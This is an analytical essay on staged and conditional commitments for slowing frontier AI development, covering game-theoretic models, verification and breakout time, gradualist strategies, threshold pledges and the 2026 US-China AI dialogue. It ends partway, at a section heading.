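# Staged and conditional commitments for AI cooperation, and how compliance can be verified

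## What a staged, conditional commitment is

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if a stated condition holds. In proposals for cooperation on artificial intelligence, the condition is usually that the other parties comply too. For example, one company might delay its next model if its rivals delay theirs, or one government might cap its data centres for as long as another does the same. A staged agreement divides these commitments into steps, and the parties move to the next step only after completing the current one. The parties may be states or frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability.

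Interest in these agreements grew during 2026, when some leaders of those companies began to argue for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one step his company would take alone, a second that needs the whole industry and a third that needs other governments.

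The second and third steps are difficult because a developer that would rather everyone slowed down than raced may still refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic had already shown this when it withdrew an earlier promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The same pressure led more than 1,200 employees of AI companies to sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government for help (Fortune, 2026).

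### Two versions of the problem

Game theorists model this situation in two standard ways, and the remedies differ. In each cell below, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. Higher is better, and the numbers are illustrative.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt:

| | B slows | B races |
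|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Convincing A that B will slow doesn't help, because A gains the most from racing when B slows.

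The stag hunt is named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. If B slows, A now gets 4 by slowing and only 3 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. Each developer does best by doing what the other does, so both slowing and both racing are stable. Assurance that B will slow is therefore enough to make slowing A's better choice. If A puts the chance that B will slow at p, slowing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should slow once p is above one half.

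How much assurance A needs depends on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, and that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because the danger makes racing far worse than mutual restraint. This is right for some payoffs. If the danger lowers the value of mutual racing from 1 to 0.2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A needs only a one-in-six chance that B will slow. But a wide gap between mutual slowing and mutual racing doesn't guarantee that a low chance is enough. If mutual racing is worth 1, mutual slowing 104 and racing alone 103, A again needs a chance of one half. The chance A needs depends on how much A loses by racing when B slows, compared with how much A loses by slowing when B races. A shared catastrophe helps the paper's argument to the extent that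 it would also ruin a developer racing alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs themselves have to change, and repetition is one way to change them. Suppose the two developers choose again every few months, and A slows until B races, then races in every later round. By racing, B gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If δ is the weight B gives to each round relative to the one before it, slowing is at least as good for B when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. Another way is to fine any developer that races against a slowing rival. A fine worth more than 2 reduces its payoff from 5 to below 3, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. This is some reason to design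 for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder game, when it is unclear which one applies.

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and writers tend to choose them according to what they think is at stake. In two papers, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumed payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone must lose ground. The model leaves out the danger of a shared accident, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arrives at a stag hunt by raising the value of neither side racing from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation and deterrence both reduce the risks.

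Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further with a model in which the kind of game depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two firms each choose a speed of development while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm gains by leaving. When the risk is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much like in the stag hunt. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is, even without a treaty. If this is roughly right, much of the disagreement over which table applies is about how likely a catastrophe is. These results assume that the firms can see each other's progress. When firms can hide new capabilities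 until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain.

### Verification and breakout time

Verification is how one party gains evidence about whether another is complying. In the stag hunt, it needs to raise A's confidence that B will slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs to make complying better for B than cheating, and a conditional commitment can do this without any outside authority. Suppose A slows but monitors B, and starts racing if it discovers in time that B is racing. B then gets 1 instead of 5. If q is the probability that A discovers the racing in time, B can expect 5(1 − q) + q from racing secretly and 3 from complying, so B does better to comply when q exceeds one half. B has reason to believe the threat because, after discovering the breach, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting.

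A surprisingly modest requirement, an even chance of detection, is enough to make cheating a poor bet, but a developer that cheats anyway still gets away with it half the time. Inspectors can also raise a false alarm by finding a violation where a party complied. That could send two honest developers back to racing, for a payoff of 1 each.

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to turn cheating into an advantage that others cannot undo. The other parties must detect the breach and respond to it in less time than that. The same limit applies when repeated rounds are meant to deter cheating, since a developer that can win the race by cheating in a single round need not fear retaliation in the next.

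Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives illustrative figures for this, using two countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, doubles every six months. After a year of compliance, the same secret effort would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes 10 months to find cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start, provided the response is quick, but too slow a year later.

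Whether catching up amounts to breakout is less clear. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before the leader caught up.

### The five parts

Suppose two companies agree not to start any training run that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The cap rises tenfold once evaluators working inside both companies report that each has met an agreed security standard. If either company exceeds the cap or shuts its evaluators out, the other may immediately start runs above the cap.

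The obligation is the cap, and its wording matters because a party can comply with a limit as written and still advance. In a podcast episode on slowing AI, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, compares a cap on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, since engineers who build a more efficient engine can go faster on the same amount of fuel.

The trigger is the event that starts, ends or changes the obligation, in this case a satisfactory report on both companies. The evidence is whatever the evaluators can see, such as training records or the security controls themselves.

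Someone then has to judge that evidence. At present, as 80,000 Hours complains, each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. A rival has little reason to trust the results. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps.

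The fifth part is what follows from success or failure. In the example, success raises the cap and failure releases the other company. A snapback is a rule that quickly restores earlier freedoms or penalties after a breach. Without such a rule, the injured party has to argue about its remedy while breakout time runs down. The last three parts have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment on verifying START, the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating how much a given act of cheating would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time.

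### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a date, which arrives regardless of what anyone has done. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to hire an independent evaluator within six months of new rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A second kind of condition is a capability of the developer's own model. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this designation requires stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy worked in a similar way and included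 a commitment to pause. People in the field call these if-then commitments. The condition concerns the company's own product, so a rival's behaviour makes no difference to them.

The third kind of trigger is the conduct of others. OpenAI added one to its framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes one company's restraint depend on another's, but it is a limited form of cooperation because it only provides for loosening safeguards to match a rival, and OpenAI decides when the condition is met. Whether a promise is conditional in this way can become a question of good faith. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that if Anthropic had meant its policy to bind only while other companies adopted equivalents, it could have written that directly into the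 policy.

A verified milestone is an event that counts only when someone has confirmed it by an agreed method. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China declare their compute and admit inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. A similar treaty could start the pause only once inspectors have matched both countries' declarations to the chips they found, so that neither government would have to rely on the other's word when it stopped.

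Of the four, only the conduct of others and the verified milestone make cooperation conditional on other parties, and the milestone does so only if it covers their steps as well as one's own. Some proposals are borderline. Late in 2026 OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Each company would still be responding to its own model's capabilities. The rule would become a conditional commitment in the sense used here if a company's duty to stop at the threshold lapsed when its rivals ignored theirs.

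People hold roughly four views on such agreements. Some would start with small steps, whose failure would do little harm, and build up from there. Others would have developers and states pledge a large step now, to take effect once enough others have joined. A third group wants the parties to agree on how to check compliance before anyone promises restraint. Sceptics would not rely on these agreements at all, some because they expect cheating and others because they prefer a law that also binds unwilling companies. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether cooperation on small matters leads to cooperation on large ones, what the record of arms control shows, how much outsiders can check about AI work in another state or company, and whether anyone can measure an AI milestone well enough to base an obligation on it.

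## The case for starting with small steps

People who distrust each other can often still risk a little trust, and gradualists build on this. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic illustration in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does the same. Whoever pays first may end up the only one to pay, so neither may be willing to start. Schelling proposed dividing the million into many small contributions. Each party then risks only one instalment at a time to test the other, and can stop if the other misses a payment.

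Dividing the exchange also discourages cheating, because a party that withholds an early instalment loses everything the other side would have given later. Repetition can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, and Schelling's parties deliberately create repetition by dividing a deal they would otherwise make only once. Two AI companies could do the same by turning a one-year pause into twelve one-month pauses, each conditional on evidence that both companies kept the last one. But a one-month pause is too large a step if a company could gain a decisive lead by cheating for a month.

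Schelling's parties have at least agreed on a schedule. The psychologist Charles Osgood asked how two hostile governments could begin when neither would sign anything. His answer, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), was a strategy he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Its main rules were:

1. Announce the step in advance, and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
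2. Make a small concession on the announced date, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a form it can check.
3. Invite a reply, but let the other side choose what kind.
4. Keep the means to retaliate, so that an opponent who exploits the concession gains little.
5. Take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

President Kennedy's 1963 suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests is the usual example of GRIT. The first concession in GRIT is unconditional, and only the later ones depend on the opponent's response. Osgood expected an opponent to read any friendly act as a trick or a sign of weakness, and thought that announcing the act and then carrying it out on time would make that reading harder to maintain. The fourth rule makes the strategy safe enough to try, but it also creates a difficulty, because a hostile government could make concessions that give up little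 and risk little too.

### What a first step can reveal

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.6 chance that B is trustworthy. A gains 10 from full cooperation and loses 30 if B cheats. The expected value of committing fully is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so A should refuse, even though B is probably honest. The deal is worth taking only if A puts the chance above 0.75.

Now suppose A proposes a first step at one tenth of the stakes. A gains 1 if B honours it and loses 3 if B cheats. If B honours it, they go on to full cooperation, which is worth another 10 to A. If dishonest partners always cheat at the first opportunity, A gains 11 from an honest partner and loses only 3 to a dishonest one. The plan's expected value is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. Starting small turns a bad bet into a good one, even though A knows no more about B at the start.

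However, a party that plans to cheat has little reason to do so at the first step. Suppose cheating brings B 1.5 times what cooperation at that step is worth. B then gains 1.5 by cheating at the first step, but 1 + 15 = 16 by honouring the first step and cheating at the second. A patient cheat therefore waits, and A gains 1 before losing 30.

| Plan | A's result with an honest B | A's result with a cheat | Worth to A at the start |
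|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fully at once | 10 | −30 | −6 |
| Small step first, cheats cheat early | 11 | −3 | 5.4 |
| Small step first, cheats wait | 11 | −29 | −5 |

A can't solve this just by watching the first step closely. If every cheat behaves well at first, A learns nothing from good behaviour, so its estimate stays at 0.6 and it should refuse to go further. But a cheat that expects A to refuse would do better to take its 1.5 now. With these numbers, the incentives balance when half of the cheats break the first step. B's good behaviour then raises A's estimate to exactly three quarters, and A goes on to full cooperation only one time in thirty, which is just rare enough to make a cheat indifferent between cheating now and waiting. The plan is worth 0.2 to A, which is still better than refusing altogether, but nearly all of the 5.4 is lost and most honest pairs never get past the small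 step.

### Making it costly to wait

Inspection and small increases in the stakes deter cheating better together than either does alone. Let q be the chance that inspectors discover B's preparations to cheat before the second step begins, in which case A stops and B gets no more. Waiting is then worth 1 + 15(1 − q) to a cheat, which falls below 1.5 only when q is above 29/30, or about 97 percent. Few inspection systems could be that reliable. If the second step merely doubles the stakes, the cheat stands to gain 3 from it instead of 15, and q only has to exceed five sixths, or about 83 percent. The same figure applies at every later step, as long as the stakes never more than double.

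A party may also cheat early because it fears that the agreement will collapse before the stakes rise, perhaps after an election. Fragility is a poor way to get cheats to act early, though, because it also discourages honest partners. Inspection, by contrast, mainly affects cheats, except when it raises false alarms.

The economist Joel Watson found another source of pressure on cheats in two papers on partnerships whose stakes can grow. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), each partner is unsure about the other, and a betrayal ends the relationship. A cheat that waits for a bigger prize risks being betrayed first by a partner that is also a cheat. In the 2002 paper, the partners fix in advance how the stakes will rise. Watson shows that two trustworthy partners can then reach full cooperation, however pessimistic they were initially, if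 they start small enough. In the 1999 paper, the partners can revise the schedule as they learn about each other, and they still start small.

This is the best theoretical support for gradualism, because it doesn't require any initial goodwill. But it is slow. If the stakes double at each step, getting from one tenth to the full amount takes four increases, or two years if inspectors need six months to report on each. In Gan's illustration, two years of compliance cut the time a secret effort needed to catch up by more than half. A schedule slow enough to expose cheats might therefore not finish before cheating became easy.

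The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a first step can show a state is trustworthy if it is a costly signal, meaning a gesture large enough that an untrustworthy state would rather not copy it but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it. The signal has to burden cheats more than honest partners. In the example above, a cheat expects 16 from entering the agreement and waiting, while an honest B expects 11 if it values cooperation as A does. An entry charge of 12 would therefore deter the honest partner but not the cheat. Admitting inspectors is a good candidate for such a signal, because an honest government gives up some secrecy while a dishonest one may give up its whole plan.

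### Steps nobody can take back

Watson's partners go slowly because they don't know each other. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas, in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), showed that parties may have to go slowly even when they know each other perfectly. In their model, each side can increase its cooperation but can never reduce it. For example, a government that has told a rival where its data centres are can't take that information back. The injured party can therefore punish the other only by withholding further cooperation, so each step must be small compared with the cooperation still to come.

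An example shows how small the steps may need to be. Two governments are disclosing secrets to each other in rounds. For each unit disclosed, the owner loses 1 and the other side gains 2. If each government discloses half of its remaining secrets in every round, any government that values the future even slightly less than the present does better by cheating, because keeping that half back now is worth more than all later exchanges. If each discloses only a tenth of what remains, a government does better by being honest as long as it values the next round at least five ninths as much as the current one. At that rate, they would have disclosed about 65 percent of their secrets after ten rounds, and some would always remain undisclosed.

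Lockwood and Thomas find a similar general result. As the parties approach full cooperation, they have less left to withhold, so the steps have to shrink. When payoffs change smoothly, cooperation levels off below the best attainable amount, although the shortfall shrinks toward zero as the parties become more patient.

A known last stage is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose both companies know that there will be exactly ten monthly pauses, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section. In month ten there is no later cooperation to protect, so each company races. In month nine, each knows that the other will race next month whatever happens, so keeping the pause does nothing to secure later cooperation, and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so neither company pauses even in month one.

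Real agreements don't have to unravel this way. In a stag hunt, cooperation can last through the final month, because slowing is each company's best reply to a rival that slows. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that one player will always return cooperation can keep selfish players cooperating until near the end, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The parties can also leave the end date open, or make sure that they will still want something from each other afterwards. They should avoid a schedule that saves the largest payoff for the final step.

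### Gradualist plans for AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is an industry proposal that comes close to GRIT. It sets out three steps, in order: embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic publicly committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. It remains free to keep developing models if nobody follows, which is roughly equivalent to keeping the means to retaliate under GRIT.

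That opening move reveals more about Anthropic the more the evaluators can see. Their presence doesn't slow the company down, so a company that meant to race could also admit them if it kept them away from its most important work. Giving them full access would be a much greater burden for such a company than for an honest one, as Kydd's argument requires. The order of the steps also makes sense, since rivals would have a way to check each other before anyone asked them to slow down. But the second step is a much bigger commitment than the first, and a company that accepts observers for a year with little difficulty can still refuse to delay a model by a month.

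The fullest account of staged commitments between governments comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China, with an appendix on how the two countries might work up to it. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

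The first step would be a joint declaration by the two heads of state. They would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also start tracking chips, make limited declarations about them and begin research on verification.

In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials would set up secure communication channels. Each year the two governments would confidentially tell each other the purposes and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware these run on, and the locations of their data centres. They would also notify each other of training runs above an agreed size, but would not share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithms.

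The third stage is to negotiate binding limits and test ways to check how chips are being used. In the fourth, the treaty takes effect. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely.

Much of this follows the logic of the models. Early steps risk little, and the two countries test their checks before either relies on them. The second stage involves disclosures that a government with something to hide would find awkward, so it could distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones better than a declaration could.

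One weakness is that the appendix contains no test for moving from one stage to the next. It describes a hoped-for sequence, which would become a staged agreement only if the parties specified what each had to show before the next stage began. Another weakness is that the fourth stage is a very large jump. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. The parties would go from exchanging information to banning training on a scale that companies had already passed, and a patient cheat would wait until then to break the agreement. A gentler version could set the first cap above the largest existing runs and lower it in steps.

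The final stage raises an extreme form of the problem of the last step. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent advantage, the other would have no later stage in which to punish it. The draft sets no fixed date for this stage, which helps. Both countries might also see the technology as a shared danger by then, which would make the stag hunt the better model. It would still be unwise to rely on trust built through data-centre declarations at that point.

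Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer governments delay an arrangement, the more likely it is that chips will spread, supply chains will loosen and AI systems will speed up AI research, all of which would make monitoring harder. The six-stage path would have to move faster than these changes.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, would begin with a more modest step, agreeing on shared terms for AI risks. Conditional commitments depend on such definitions. If one government promises to report every serious loss of control over an AI system, the other has to know what counts as "serious" and as "loss of control". Otherwise it can't tell a broken promise from an honest disagreement about definitions. But agreeing on terms requires almost nothing else of either side, so by itself it would be weak evidence of their intentions.

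### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China took a step of roughly this size in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, where they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

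The two governments published almost identical wording on this, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses AI. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the November exchange to mean the presidents' own meeting that month, which left it unclear whether officials would meet separately.

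Neither passage limits what either country may build. The White House gave no start date for the channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Liu's shared terms could help fill these gaps.

Trump was plainly not offering restraint. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said that a country in the lead does not open up its work to others (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This last remark matters more for gradualists, because nearly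 every later step in the MIRI sequence requires some openness.

By November the two sides were still building the channel, according to a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. That would be a useful addition, because two governments that test models in similar ways can more easily agree later on what action a test result should trigger.

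Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and an intention to draw up an "action plan" for overall relations, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

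The American side made two larger claims in the following days. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change of tone, since he had argued that regulation would help China. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

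Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go further than the two countries' 2024 understanding on AI control over nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have yet to settle which military decisions count and how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, neither could show that the other had broken the rule, so neither could make its own restraint depend on the other's compliance.

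Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observes that the Chinese readout did not mention chips. Osgood would not have seen this competition alone as fatal, since GRIT allows a government to stay firm in one area while making concessions in another. But GRIT also calls for a concession, and neither government has announced one that would require it to give up anything in AI.

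Some observers of the summit think the two governments could build trust on easier matters first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that progress on farm trade could increase mutual trust (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Such progress might improve the mood, and it would show that each government can carry out a deal. It would be much weaker evidence about AI, because a government can keep a farm trade deal and still intend to race on AI.

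Agreeing to the incident channel is also limited evidence of good faith, because each government would want an early warning of a serious AI accident in the other country even if it planned to race. The channel's immediate value is that it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is also the purpose that Scher and colleagues give for the communication channels in their second stage. Its use could provide better evidence of good faith. If an AI system in one country damaged networks in the other, the victim would see whether a warning came, how quickly it came and whether it was true.

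The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Advance notice of the largest training runs would be a reasonable second step if they wanted one that tested intentions. Both countries could still train whatever they liked, but each would have to tell its rival something it would otherwise keep secret, and the rival could check the notices against what its own intelligence services found.

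## The case for pledges that take effect when enough others join

Exchanging notices of training runs would be an easy way to test intentions, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. A threshold pledge skips that step and commits each signatory to slow down, but only once a stated set of parties has signed. If too few sign, the pledge lapses and the parties that did sign are still free to race.

A threshold pledge addresses the usual reason for refusing to go first, because no company has to hold back until enough others join. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

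### Vetoes and free-riders

Suppose each of five companies must give up 6 to slow down. Each one that slows makes the world safer, which is worth 2 to each of the five, including the one that slowed.

| Companies that slow | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | – |

Without a pledge, this is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. A company that slows loses 6 and gets back only 2, so each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. All five race and get 0, but each would get 4 if they all slowed.

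Now suppose the companies draft a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. If the other four have signed, the fifth gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the pledge fails, and the fifth gets the same payoff whether or not it signed. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and is sometimes better, because no company can benefit from the others slowing down without slowing down itself.

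Requiring unanimity gives every company a veto. One company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can keep all five racing. Even a company that wants the deal can exploit its veto by waiting to sign last. The other four stand to gain 16 between them, so it could demand almost that much for its signature, perhaps as an exemption for its next model.

A threshold of four removes the veto but brings back free-riding. If four companies sign and one refuses, the signers get 2 each and the holdout gets 8, twice what it would get by joining them. Every company would like to be the holdout, but if two or more refuse, the pledge fails. If they can't agree on who stays out and each decides independently, signing and refusing are equally attractive when each company signs with a probability of two thirds. The pledge then takes effect only 46 percent of the time.

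The better threshold depends on why companies refuse. If each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, such as a hostile board, a unanimous pledge succeeds 59 percent of the time and a threshold of four succeeds 92 percent of the time, so the lower threshold is clearly better. If companies refuse mainly to free-ride, unanimity is better. It is hard to tell which case applies, because companies that want to free-ride have an incentive to claim they are refusing for an unrelated reason.

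Treaty drafters face the same choice when they decide what will bring a treaty into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later it still has not. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and India never signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

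The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a looser rule. It would take effect once 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol therefore survived the United States' withdrawal in 2001, but the United States could then free-ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. The withdrawal also gave Russia a veto it could bargain with, because the remaining countries could not reach 55 percent without it. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

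Weighting companies by compute, as the Kyoto Protocol weighted countries by emissions, would suit AI better than simply counting them. A pledge could take effect once developers with, say, 90 percent of the compute used for frontier training had signed. It would then need the largest companies to join, but no small company could block it.

### Getting companies to sign

Economists call such a promise an assurance contract. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a simple version in which neighbours offer money for a streetlight and get it back if the total falls short. With some technical restrictions on how people play, every equilibrium is efficient, so the neighbours build the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs.

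The result assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. AI companies don't know how much their rivals value slowing down, because that depends on each rival's private view of the danger and on how close it thinks it is to a breakthrough. Bagnoli and Lipman suggest that people who are unsure what others would give may offer too little, since each weighs the money saved by contributing less against the risk that the project fails.

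Refunds also seem to help in practice. List's *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports a field experiment in which a university asked 3,000 households for money, and promising a refund increased contributions. Announcing that the university already had 67 percent of its goal, rather than 10 percent, increased contributions nearly sixfold. Donors to a university aren't competing with one another, but this result is some reason to announce the first signatures on an AI pledge publicly.

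A threshold pledge can also fail when everyone wants it. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates this with a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if every resident agrees to help. Everyone agreeing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody agreeing. If signing up takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects one neighbour to refuse will stay at home, and the project will fail as expected. AI companies would face larger burdens, such as legal fees and nervous investors, so doubts about one another could easily defeat a pledge that all five favoured.

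Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays the signers if the contract fails. Suppose a foundation promises 1 to each company that signs the unanimous pledge if the pledge fails. A company that signs gets 4 if the other four sign and 1 if they don't, while a company that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is strictly better whatever the company believes about its rivals, so all five sign and the foundation pays nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a signer as earning "free money" when the others don't sign. The payment only has to outweigh the small cost of signing, so paying companies this large is less extravagant than it sounds.

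Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested a version of this in the lab. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects worth about 600 to the group on average, and each member knew only what a project was worth to them. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin. A bonus of 20 percent on early pledges, payable only if the campaign failed, raised the success rate by more than half. When the bonus also covered late pledges, people rushed to contribute at the end, and some campaigns failed in the resulting confusion. A sponsor of an AI pledge should therefore probably reward the first companies to sign.

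The bonus addresses a company's doubt that enough others will sign, but it doesn't prevent free-riding. Under a threshold of four, a company that expects the other four to sign would still rather stay out and get 8 than sign and get 4. The pledge will succeed either way, so the bonus doesn't affect its choice. The bonus also wouldn't make an unwilling company slow down. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each participant's valuation is private and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a known maximum. In large groups, the contract that earns the organiser the most then succeeds only half the time.

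The LessWrong post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes the related objection that these contracts probably can't raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. This objection is weaker for frontier developers, who are few and easy to identify, but it is still hard to know how much each would give up to see the others slow down.

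### Letting each party name its condition

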